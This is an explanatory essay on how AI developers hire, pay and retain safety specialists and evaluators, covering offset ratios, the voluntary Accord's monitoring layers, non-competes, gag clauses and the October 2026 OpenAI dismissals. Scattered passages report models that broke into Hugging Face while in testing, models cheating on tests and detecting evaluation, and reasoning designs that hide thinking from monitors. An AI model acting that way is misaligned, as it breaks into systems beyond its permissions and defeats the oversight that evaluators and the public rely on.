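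A developer may also refuse to let its staff publish, particularly if their results show that its models are dangerous. A commenter on Shlegeris's post noted that researchers elsewhere are freer to publish such evidence, but that the careless developer may be more sceptical of results it didn't produce itself. Internal evidence may therefore be more persuasive to executives but less likely to reach anyone else.

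Some safety research also speeds up AI development, as training on human feedback arguably did. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research does.

### Warning people outside

Specialists inside a developer can learn about a danger before anyone outside does, and warn people outside. New recruits probably overestimate this way of reducing risk more than any other. Developers share their most sensitive information with only a few trusted people, who are mostly senior. An employee who goes public will probably lose access to such information, so they may have only one chance to give a warning. Choosing when to give it is also hard, because evidence that convinces a specialist may look ambiguous to a politician, and waiting for clearer evidence could take too long.

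Employers can use money to discourage staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. The practice became public, and the anger that followed made the company stop. But this practice was unusually easy to prove and fix. An outsider would find it much harder to check a claim that an unreleased model is deceiving its testers.

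Speaking anonymously, as many of Mills's sources did, protects the employee but gives a regulator less to investigate. Current employees can also press management directly. According to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities, publicly and privately, and got meaningful clarifications and commitments. Employees in any job can do this, so it is only a weak argument for moving safety specialists in particular.

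### Anthropic or Google DeepMind

In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Mark Xu argues for sending more safety researchers to Google DeepMind because of how dangerous its models might become. He argues that DeepMind has the talent and computers to build the most capable models, so safety researchers should want it to have a strong safety team. Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for them to work, which may draw more of them there than would be best for the public. Xu had also heard secondhand that many join Anthropic without considering DeepMind.

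Some people replied that strong researchers gain from working together. Others thought DeepMind would be too hard to change because it belongs to a much larger company with more bureaucracy, so a newcomer might have more influence at Anthropic. One person, who had spent at least tens of hours trying to understand and influence the culture of both, considered DeepMind "too intractably far gone" but thought Anthropic might still become good enough. Another thought people underrated DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had supported an international AI research body modelled on CERN. This person admitted that it was unclear how much Hassabis's opinions would matter, since Google has ultimate control.

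Xu accepted that office politics at DeepMind might make researchers less productive, but thought this mattered most if their impact came mainly from the research itself, which seemed "not that plausible". This position is awkward because the critics think influence over the company is the hardest thing to get at DeepMind. If the research matters more than Xu thinks, bureaucracy is a smaller problem than getting computing power and permission to publish.

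Under the formula, Xu's proposal must meet a much stricter condition than Shlegeris's. McAleese estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had 40 safety staff and DeepMind had 30. If the two companies are equally dangerous and k is 50, moving one person from Anthropic to DeepMind helps only if that person is at least 82% as effective there as at Anthropic. Because the teams are so similar in size, a modest loss of productivity would cancel the benefit. The counts are unreliable, and if Anthropic's team is much larger, the required effectiveness would be lower.

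In the post, Xu worried that Anthropic might run into trouble because it didn't own its computers, but by September 2026 Mowshowitz thought the company had the strongest public models. That weakens the argument that safety staff matter most at DeepMind. But a quarter of the technical staff who recently left DeepMind joined Anthropic. If safety researchers followed the same pattern, the imbalance that worried Xu has grown.

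### Whether to join a developer at all

Some people in AI safety advise against joining any frontier developer. They argue that these companies mainly make AI more powerful, that none has a workable plan for controlling models smarter than people, and that their safety work mostly makes it easier to keep building more powerful AI. They expect commercial incentives to prevent anyone from changing this from inside. They think e in the formula is close to zero at every frontier developer, and perhaps negative.

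OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 show that developers sometimes act against their commercial incentives. But the company stopped training for only weeks, and it intends to build more powerful models. Some insiders told Mills that companies should stop training new models entirely. Someone who thinks a temporary delay is worth very little can accept that safety staff caused this one and still advise people not to join.

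A related objection is that safety staff make a developer look more responsible than it is, which may reassure politicians and help it recruit idealistic engineers. If this weakens regulation, risk rises at every developer. Suppose ten specialists join a developer that had none and cut its risk from 10% to 8.2%. If their presence also weakened regulation, adding 0.4 percentage points of risk at each of five developers, the public would be worse off.

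There isn't much sign of an effect that large. OpenAI employs many safety specialists, but California sued it, and CBS News reports that politicians from both main American parties have backed limits on AI development. When Kim sued, SpaceX was about to attempt the largest stock market flotation in history even though xAI had no visible safety team, so a lack of such staff apparently didn't put investors off. This is weak evidence, because xAI is only part of SpaceX. The effect on recruitment is more plausible. Many people find research on AI catastrophes strange, so a company that only wants goodwill can find cheaper ways to get it, but those who take the research seriously include some of the engineers it would most like to hire.

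80,000 Hours takes a middle position, saying "it's complicated". Its guide, last substantially updated in August 2024, draws on three surveys of people it considers experts. The organization thinks most jobs at a frontier developer mainly speed up AI, while some alignment and security jobs are among the best ways to reduce the risk. It therefore expects e to vary a lot with the job, the company and the person. This fits the cases above better than a single rule for all developers, but the surveys collected opinions and didn't measure how much anyone had changed at a developer.

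The guide also warns that colleagues may persuade a specialist to take the risks less seriously, and that generous pay makes it harder to leave. Xu's post warns that the public may come to see developers' safety staff as "corrupted" after an AI disaster. So far, working at a developer doesn't seem to have ruled out independent jobs later. People who replied to the post pointed out that Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK government's AI institute, and that Beth Barnes had worked at both companies before founding METR.

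Another proposal is to place specialists at the companies that use AI, such as banks and hospitals. Its supporters point to aviation, where airlines have to employ safety staff even though Boeing and Airbus build the planes. Some failures occur only after a company connects a model to its own data and gives it permission to act, and the developer can't foresee all of them. Many of these jobs would suit people from ordinary security or risk management, so companies could fill them without hiring alignment researchers away from other employers.

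This assumes that most of the harm will come from models in general use. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, so specialists working for its customers couldn't have stopped them, although good defenders at the companies under attack might have limited the damage. The developers are also debating whether to keep their most powerful models for internal use only. If they do, specialists at banks and hospitals will never see or test those models.

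## How pay and supply respond when developers hire from the same pool

A developer that pays enough can fill some of its new safety jobs with people who would otherwise have worked outside the field. Unlike hiring from rivals, this doesn't reduce protection at other developers, so the effect of a hiring drive depends heavily on how many newcomers it attracts.

### What happens to a hundred new posts

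Suppose one employer creates new posts for specialists. To fill them it has to raise pay, and other employers then have to match the raise or lose people. Two numbers determine the result:

- ε_s is how strongly supply responds to pay, meaning the percentage by which the number of specialists grows when pay rises by 1%.
- ε_d is how strongly other employers cut back, meaning the percentage by which their staff shrinks when pay rises by 1%.

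Pay rises until there are enough people to fill the posts. As long as the posts are few compared with the whole field, newcomers fill a share of

ε_s / (ε_s + ε_d)

and the rest come from other employers.

In a field of 1,000 specialists, with invented values of 0.3 for ε_s and 0.7 for ε_d, 100 new posts push pay up by 10%. The higher pay brings 30 new people into the field, and the other 70 hires come from other employers. If a specialist removes the same amount of risk everywhere, the offset ratio is 0.7, because the 70 moves only relocate risk and the net reduction comes from the 30 newcomers.

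This is an expensive way to get 30 people. If everyone in the field gets the 10% raise, the total wage bill goes up by about 13% for 3% more specialists.

The shares change over the years because people need time to train. In the table below, the values of ε_s are again invented and ε_d stays at 0.7.

| Time since the posts opened | ε_s | Rise in pay | Newcomers | Taken from other employers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
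| A few months | 0.05 | 13% | 7 | 93 |
| A year or two | 0.3 | 10% | 30 | 70 |
| Five years or more | 1.5 | 5% | 68 | 32 |

ε_d could also grow with time, which would slow the improvement. A nonprofit that can't afford the new salaries may keep its staff for a year out of loyalty and then lose them.

The average doesn't show which employers lose the most staff. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 specialists work at developers, which can afford to match most of a raise (ε_d = 0.4), and 400 work at nonprofits, universities and government bodies, which can't (ε_d = 1.15). The average is still 0.7, but 46 of the 70 people now come from the second group, which had only 40% of the specialists.

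### Six companies with the same deadline

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's term for AI) could set off a hiring drive of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control: each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The Accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

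According to CNA (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same day.

Two of the six have announced outside appointments since signing. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. It had already said it would pay for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to work inside Anthropic, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it linked to the Accord, according to ITPro.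 Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The other four signatories don't seem to have named an auditor yet.

These appointments take a large share of the staff at some very small organisations. METR had around 35 employees this summer, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and fewer than 50 in October, according to CNBC. McAleese counted 19 people at Apollo in 2025, so even if Apollo has grown since, its team at OpenAI may be a fifth or more of its staff.

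Teams of six may also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

The Accord's effect on other employers can so far only be inferred. Suppose each of the six companies hires 20 people for its internal team from a field of 1,000. At the shares in the table's first row, 8 of the 120 would be newcomers and 112 would come from other jobs in the field. Some of those jobs would be on the signatories' own safety teams, so one company's new overseer could leave a gap in another's safety staff.

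Developers may not all hire from the same pool. Checking whether a control works is similar to internal auditing, which banks have done for decades, so developers could recruit auditors. A developer can also move its own engineers into these roles, as Anthropic has done for security work. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that developers rely heavily on their existing engineers to build safety measures into products. A company in a hurry could also rename an existing safety team, which would have no effect on the labour market and little effect on safety.

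New laws may add to the demand for auditors. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that Illinois passed an auditing law in July and that Massachusetts legislators are considering a stricter one, which would require annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin finds that there aren't enough people with the right skills for a system that demanding.

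### Who can't match the pay

External evaluators can nearly match the developers' salaries but not their equity grants. METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and Business Standard reports that METR advertised jobs paying up to $503,000. That is about 9% less than the top base pay OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness, the job that went to Scandinaro.

METR's president, Chris Painter, has said that METR pays close to what AI companies do but offers no equity, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Equity and bonuses can be worth far more than a salary. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* reports that the investor Deedy Das claimed in June 2025 that Meta was offering AI staff more than $2 million a year. Das was describing AI jobs in general. He added that Meta was still losing people to OpenAI and Anthropic, so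 money isn't the only thing specialists care about.

METR's main problem is hiring rather than money. CNBC reports that METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The $71 million would pay 35 people the top advertised salary for four years, ignoring all other costs. Yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, still couldn't hire enough researchers. The supply elasticity ε_s for experienced evaluators seems to be close to zero in the short run.

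Some evaluators do leave to work for AI developers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading models' written reasoning, lists Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak at the UK's AI Security Institute, both of which test AI models. By October 2026 both researchers were at OpenAI, which dismissed them that month along with a third researcher. Balesni and Korbak told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

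A developer can also try to buy a whole evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

Universities and most small nonprofits can't offer a safety researcher anything like $503,000. They have probably lost more people relative to their size than METR has, but nobody seems to have counted.

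Intelligence agencies are among the employers losing security staff to AI developers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been OpenAI's global head of corporate security since August 2025.

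A counterintelligence officer who leaves government for a developer protects one company instead of the whole country, so the offset ratio should include that loss. But counterintelligence agencies are large and train their own recruits, so one departure should matter much less to them than to an evaluator with 35 people. A bigger worry may be that developers will hire impostors, because a company that has to fill a job by the end of the month has less time to check applicants. Constantin quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, which warns that people apply for its jobs under false identities.

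People also move from developers to evaluators. Barnes did, and Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that METR's other staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Painter thought more company staff might join if there were clear regulation. Anthropic's recent stock-market listing could also help, because people who have made a fortune from their shares can afford to take a job without equity.

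### Evaluators who may want a job at the company they test

When METR tests a model from OpenAI, the person writing the report may later work at OpenAI. Even without a job offer, the evaluator may be influenced by the suspicion that a harsh report would hurt their chances of being hired. The prospect of a job could also make them look harder for flaws, since finding one that OpenAI's own staff missed is a good way to impress the company. There seems to be no evidence on which effect is stronger among AI evaluators.

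Evaluators also have reason to go easy on the companies that give them access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes a power imbalance and potential conflicts of interest. An evaluator that depends on a company both for access and for its staff's next jobs is in a weak position to criticise it.

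Infobae reports that METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees, though it accepts free use of their models. This rule doesn't cover the salaries that METR's staff may hope to earn at those companies later. Evaluators could require a waiting period before their staff join a company they have tested, but this would make evaluation jobs less attractive, and METR already can't fill its posts.

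Hiring staff away from evaluators can do a lot of harm even if every report is honest, because one evaluator may help to protect several developers. Suppose 20 of the 70 people in the earlier example come from evaluators, and each removed three times as much risk there as in the new job. The hundred new posts then remove 100 units of risk, but the departures add 110 elsewhere (60 from the evaluators and 50 from other employers). The offset ratio rises from 0.7 to 1.1, so the hiring drive makes the public less safe despite bringing in 30 newcomers.

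### Training more specialists

MATS is one of the main ways into the field. It has supported several hundred scholars since 2021, according to *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026). The share of scholars who go on to safety jobs would be a poor measure of how much a programme enlarges the field, because some would have found such jobs anyway and others may get posts that would have gone to equally good candidates from outside the programme.

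The shortage of senior supervisors also makes employers very cautious about whom they hire. MATS Research found that employers trust credentials, interviews and even publications less than a recommendation from a respected colleague who has worked with the candidate. Employers often found three-month fellowship projects too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some wanted four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Better screening would help employers choose among junior candidates, but it wouldn't increase the number of supervisors.

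A hiring drive that takes supervisors can therefore reduce future supply. Suppose 100 senior researchers each train two people a year. If developers hire 20 of them for oversight jobs without trainees, the field gains 40 fewer people a year, or 120 over three years. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats ε_s as fixed. A developer could avoid much of this loss by letting its new hires keep supervising fellows.

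### The people in IT consultancies

Schons and colleagues looked for machine-learning researchers who already have the technical skills but work outside the field. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning consulting and together employed about 3.27 million people. They tested keyword filters and language models on 585 profiles that two people had rated by hand, then used these methods to judge employees' LinkedIn profiles.

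Their central estimate was 1,121 people with strong research skills, with an 80% confidence interval from 252 to 3,165. The central figure is almost twice McAleese's 2025 estimate of the size of the whole technical safety field.

That number is shaky, however. The final method recognised 79% of the qualified people in the test set and correctly rejected 92.6% of the rest. Wrongly accepting 7.4% of 3.27 million employees would produce about 240,000 false positives, so the estimate depends heavily on how rare Schons and colleagues assumed such researchers are in consultancies. The method could fail badly where they couldn't judge individual profiles. It found only nine machine-learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which they acknowledge is implausible.

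Schons and colleagues ran a work trial that gives more direct evidence. They approached 97 companies, received 20 applications and invited eight to spend three days on a real research task. The eight had to write code that removes the influence of selected data from a model in stages, and build it into an existing test system. Three scored above 90% and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional one, and three failed. Their prices ranged from nothing to $350 an hour.

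So at least some consultancies can do this work well, and a developer or evaluator can hire them without taking staff from another safety team. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty may be an early example. But even the best consultancies wanted an outsider, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the direction. A thousand consultants would ease the shortage of people to carry out projects but increase the demand for project leaders.

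### How much of the work AI can do

Schons and colleagues also gave the task to AI agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which scored between 30 and 40% and failed every time. That result is out of date because the trials took place in the summer of 2025, and the length of tasks that frontier models can complete has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, that length would have grown about thirteenfold between the trials and November 2026.

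More importantly for evaluators, METR reported in the same update that it had asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models improve fastest at work that a computer can check, such as code, and more slowly at work that takes judgment, such as deciding what to test.

If AI halves the time a specialist needs for 60% of the job and doesn't help with the rest, the whole job takes 70% as long and each specialist gets about 43% more done. In a field of 600 people, that is equivalent to adding more than 250 specialists without taking any from another employer. If AI did the 60% entirely by itself, each specialist could do at most two and a half times as much as before, because the other 40% would still take as long.

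Senior staff probably gain the most. Employers told MATS Research that experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has designed something badly, while juniors often accept it. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Hiring senior staff instead of juniors would help a developer with a post to fill now but worsen the shortage of supervisors later.

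More capable models also need more testing. Some evaluators told Axios that companies now give them days instead of weeks to test a model before release. Models have become better at cheating on tests and at detecting when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. Evaluators could therefore fall further behind even if AI makes them much more productive.

### What happened when foreign hospitals hired Philippine nurses

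Developers often hope that high pay will eventually solve the shortage by attracting more people. Abarcar and Theoharides (2024) tested a similar idea in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*. After the United States made more visas available to foreign nurses in the 2000s, far more Filipinos enrolled in nursing courses, and colleges expanded to take them. For each nurse who emigrated, about nine additional people obtained a nursing licence in the Philippines, although many people had feared that the visas would drain nurses from the country.

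If developers are like the American hospitals, then nonprofits, universities and government institutes are like the Philippines. Many people might train as safety specialists in the hope of a job at Anthropic. Those who didn't get one could work for METR or a government institute, so the organisations that lose staff today could end up with more staff than they started with.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect in AI safety. A Philippine college could open another nursing course, but the safety field can't quickly produce more research supervisors. A nursing degree also takes about four years, and nobody knows what a safety specialist will need to know four years from now. McAleese's estimate of 21% growth a year shows that the field can expand, but not how much of that growth was a response to pay.

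The quality of newcomers may fall too. Abarcar and Theoharides found that a smaller proportion of candidates passed the licensing exam as nursing courses grew. The exam kept out the weakest candidates, but AI safety has no equivalent. In the hundred-post example, if the 30 newcomers are only half as effective as the people who moved, the offset ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.82.

How many people train for these jobs will also depend on whether they expect the jobs to last. Students won't spend years training as auditors if the companies could abandon audits before the training ends. The Accord is voluntary, so it gives them less reason to train than a law like the one Massachusetts is considering. Anyone who starts training because of either one won't be ready to work until long after the December deadline.

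## How developers keep specialists and their knowledge in

Training a replacement takes longer than most developers can wait, so they also try to keep specialists from leaving, or at least from taking their knowledge with them. Money mainly helps retain the specialists, while secrecy terms and publishing rules limit what they can share. A non-compete keeps both specialists and their knowledge from rivals by barring departing employees from working for a rival for a set time.

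### Shares and retention payments

Developers pay their staff partly in shares that vest (become the employee's to keep) over several years, commonly four. A specialist who gets $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years gives up $3 million by leaving after one. A rival therefore has to offer about $3 million on top of its normal pay, or about $9 million if the shares have tripled in value since the grant.

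A rich developer can compensate a new hire for the unvested shares they give up. METR offers no equity, and a government institute can't come close to matching the amount. Unvested shares therefore deter moves to evaluators, which may protect several developers at once, more than they deter moves between large developers. Staff also risk more money by objecting, because people who are dismissed usually lose their unvested shares along with their jobs.

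Competition for recruits has weakened this hold slightly. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had stopped making new employees wait six months for their first shares to vest.

A retention payment is a bonus for staying until a certain date, which the employee may have to repay if they leave earlier. It keeps specialists in their current jobs, so nobody loses the protection their work provides in the meantime. But a developer that pays to keep its evaluators through a major release may see them all leave the month after.

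### Non-competes and paid leave

Google DeepMind has used non-competes in Britain to stop some staff from working for rivals for months after they quit. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, which drew on a 2025 Business Insider report, some senior researchers had to take a full year of paid "garden leave", during which they remained employees but couldn't take another job. One former employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would want to hire someone who couldn't start until then.

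Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, advised people not to sign non-compete contracts, according to *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* in Tom's Hardware. Google said at the time that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests, and it doesn't seem to have announced any change since.

English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect interests such as confidential information. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) notes that the law sets no maximum length and doesn't generally require the employer to pay the person during that time. More than five million British workers have such clauses, according to The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026). Portfolio managers at top London hedge funds often have to wait 18 months to two years before joining a competitor, so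 DeepMind's terms aren't extreme by the standards of finance.

The British government plans to change this. On 9 October 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised a law to stop non-competes from being a barrier to hiring for promising start-ups, according to LBC's *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*. More than 20 start-up founders had already asked for a ban on long restrictions in a letter published by Inherent Labs, an AI company founded by former DeepMind staff, the Ukrainian site Internetua reports.

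The autumn Budget confirmed that the law would cover the whole economy but left almost everything else open, including whether to ban the clauses or limit their length and whether the law will affect existing contracts, according to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026). The government intends to publish its detailed position in early 2027. A law may not follow, because British governments have been considering reform since 2016 without passing one, as Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026) recounts.

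Britain's Competition and Markets Authority recommends banning non-compete clauses for employees below a certain salary and limiting their length for those above it, according to Withers' *The Competition And Markets Authority Publishes Response On Reform Of Non-compete Clauses* (2026). Most DeepMind researchers would presumably earn more than the threshold, so only the time limit would help them. The previous government's proposed limit would have cut a year's wait to three months. But employers can delay moves in much the same way with long notice periods and garden leave, and some lengthened theirs in response to that proposal, according to Mondaq.

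California has banned almost all non-competes, while Florida now allows them to last four years. A federal court blocked a near-total nationwide ban in 2024, according to Insurance Journal (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so they can't use non-competes to keep most of their staff. Under a California law in force since 2024, non-competes are also void wherever the employee signed them, though an English court wouldn't have to follow that law.

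### Whether holding people back lowers risk

A developer has some good reasons for wanting a delay. It needs time to find a successor, and it may have spent years training the person who is leaving. A non-compete keeps secrets from rivals during the months when they are worth most. Confidentiality terms protect secrets less well, because breaches are hard to prove and an employer can prove them only after the information has gone, as TheCityUK's *Long term competitiveness* argues on behalf of the finance industry. Even Damien Couture, a trader whose former hedge fund sued him over a non-compete, told The Irish Times that companies need such agreements.

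The best-known evidence on how non-compete clauses affect mobility comes from Michigan, which banned them until 1985, when a broader antitrust reform removed the ban, apparently by accident. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in states that still didn't enforce non-competes. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states. The drop was roughly twice as large for inventors whose skills were specific to one company or who worked in a narrow technical field, which describes many safety specialists.

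Most of the moves still happened. This weakens the case for non-competes, because a specialist who leaves anyway protects nobody during the waiting period.

In the earlier ten-person move between equally dangerous developers, the offset ratio was 0.20. If the ten have to wait a year to start, the old developer's loss begins at once but the new developer's gain begins a year later, so the ratio over the first two years doubles to 0.40. Six months' leave raises it to 0.27 over the same period.

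Non-competes should do better when moves are harmful. Suppose 100 specialists each want to make a move that would add two units of risk a year at the old developer and remove one a year at the new one. The table shows the totals over two years if a one-year non-compete stops none of them, or the 8% or 16% suggested by evidence from Michigan.

| | Moves that still happen | Risk added at the old developer | Risk removed at the new one | Net increase |
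| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No non-compete | 100 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| One-year wait, 8% stay | 92 | 368 | 92 | 276 |
| One-year wait, 16% stay | 84 | 336 | 84 | 252 |

Total risk goes up even though every move the clause prevents would have been harmful. The clause would have to prevent more than a third of the moves to reduce total risk within two years. Over a longer period, it would need to prevent a smaller share, because the idle year would matter less.

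The Michigan figures may understate how strongly a non-compete holds someone who has signed one, since they average over all inventors in the state, including those who hadn't. They also come from an economy dominated by car makers. On the other hand, DeepMind pays people during their non-competes, which makes leaving easier than under an unpaid one.

Waiting does further damage in a field that changes this quickly. If task lengths keep doubling every four months, a specialist who takes a year off comes back to models that can handle tasks eight times as long. Some specialists never come back. *The Firm Strikes Back* (Marx, 2011), which drew on interviews with 52 patent holders and a survey of 1,029 engineers, found that people with non-competes were more likely to leave their technical field when they changed jobs, to avoid being sued. When a safety specialist leaves the field this way,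 every developer loses access to their skills.

The argument about training has some support. Starr (2019), in *Consider This*, compared American states and found that workers got 14% more training where non-competes were moderately enforceable than where they weren't enforceable, but earned about 4% less. More training would be very valuable in a field that is short of supervisors, but lower pay attracts fewer newcomers. Under the supply figures used earlier, 4% lower pay would shrink the field by about 1% within a year or two and 6% after five years.

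California's developers also keep people without non-competes. Anthropic's two-year retention rate in 2025 was slightly higher than DeepMind's, and growth in the value of Anthropic's shares may have contributed more to this retention than any contract did.

A non-compete makes more sense for someone whose job is to make models more capable. Keeping a pretraining researcher idle for a year may slow a rival, and developers might take more care if the race between them were less close. A developer that wanted its contracts to lower total risk could therefore keep non-competes for those researchers and exempt its safety and security staff. This distinction would be hard to apply to people who do both kinds of work, and there are more of them now that OpenAI has merged its safety and research teams.

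Banning non-competes could also hinder safety work inside developers. Andrew Czechowski, a lawyer quoted in City AM's *Lawyers raise red flags over Labour’s non-compete shake-up*, expects employers to share less confidential information with staff who seem likely to leave. Safety specialists could then lose access to the systems they are supposed to check.

### Confidentiality and criticism

Confidentiality terms let people leave but forbid them to take secrets with them. Every developer uses these terms, which protect security as well as profits. A departing security engineer knows where the defences are weak, and anyone who worked on a frontier model knows things that would help others copy it.

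But a specialist also learns which safeguards failed and which tests gave misleading results. Their new employer could use that knowledge to avoid the same mistakes, usually with little harm to the old one. A broad confidentiality clause covers these lessons too, and a careful specialist will not discuss anything they are unsure they may share. Developers could fix this by listing the kinds of safety findings that departing staff may share.

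A non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the employer, is much harder to justify as protection. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI who refused to sign one could lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo said he had given up equity to remain free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. When OpenAI ended the practice, it also released most former employees from the clause.

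Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that in June 2024 more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking for better whistleblower protection. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers disclosed a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegal. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley then took up the matter.

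IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a similar dispute at Google DeepMind in autumn 2026. Two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work revealed that their British contracts barred them for life from criticising the company. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, had formally raised the clause in September and said nothing had changed.

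On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. Days later Google said it had removed the post-employment part from new hires' contracts, but existing contracts still contain it.

British law makes such a clause void where it would prevent a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health. One DeepMind employee thought the clause was probably unenforceable but would intimidate people anyway. That seems right, because few people will test a contract in court to publish a warning that might be wrong. Google says staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels, but that doesn't help a regulator who needs to hear about the problem.

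### Limits on publishing

A developer can also keep knowledge in by not letting its researchers publish it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a stricter internal review. Current and former staff told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back some results that might have helped competitors or made its Gemini models look bad. A person close to DeepMind said the company still routinely published work on security flaws, after giving the companies concerned time to fix them.

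A short delay in publishing makes sense when a paper describes a way to break into a model that people are using. Delaying other safety research mostly makes it less useful. If a method is useful for two years before newer models make it obsolete, a six-month embargo deprives other developers of a quarter of the benefit. A rival that can't read a paper also has more reason to hire the person who wrote it, so limits on publishing may increase the staff moves that other contract terms are meant to prevent.

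Outside evaluators also face limits. Anthropic lets its staff share information with METR except in some categories, such as model design, which it considers too likely to leak. According to Mowshowitz, the terms of Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI let the company ask for confidential evidence to be cut from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.

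### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and Korbak, the two former evaluators mentioned earlier, and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

That summer all three had been urging OpenAI to keep its models' written reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it. They worried about new designs in which models would do more of their reasoning where nobody could see it. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to agree to avoid such designs. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Balesni gave Greenblatt a version that he said contained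 no company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Greenblatt also worked on the investigation. Korbak had argued internally that METR might not get enough access, while OpenAI wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and within weeks the company began looking for the leaker. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the chats were set to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings held at the same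 time.

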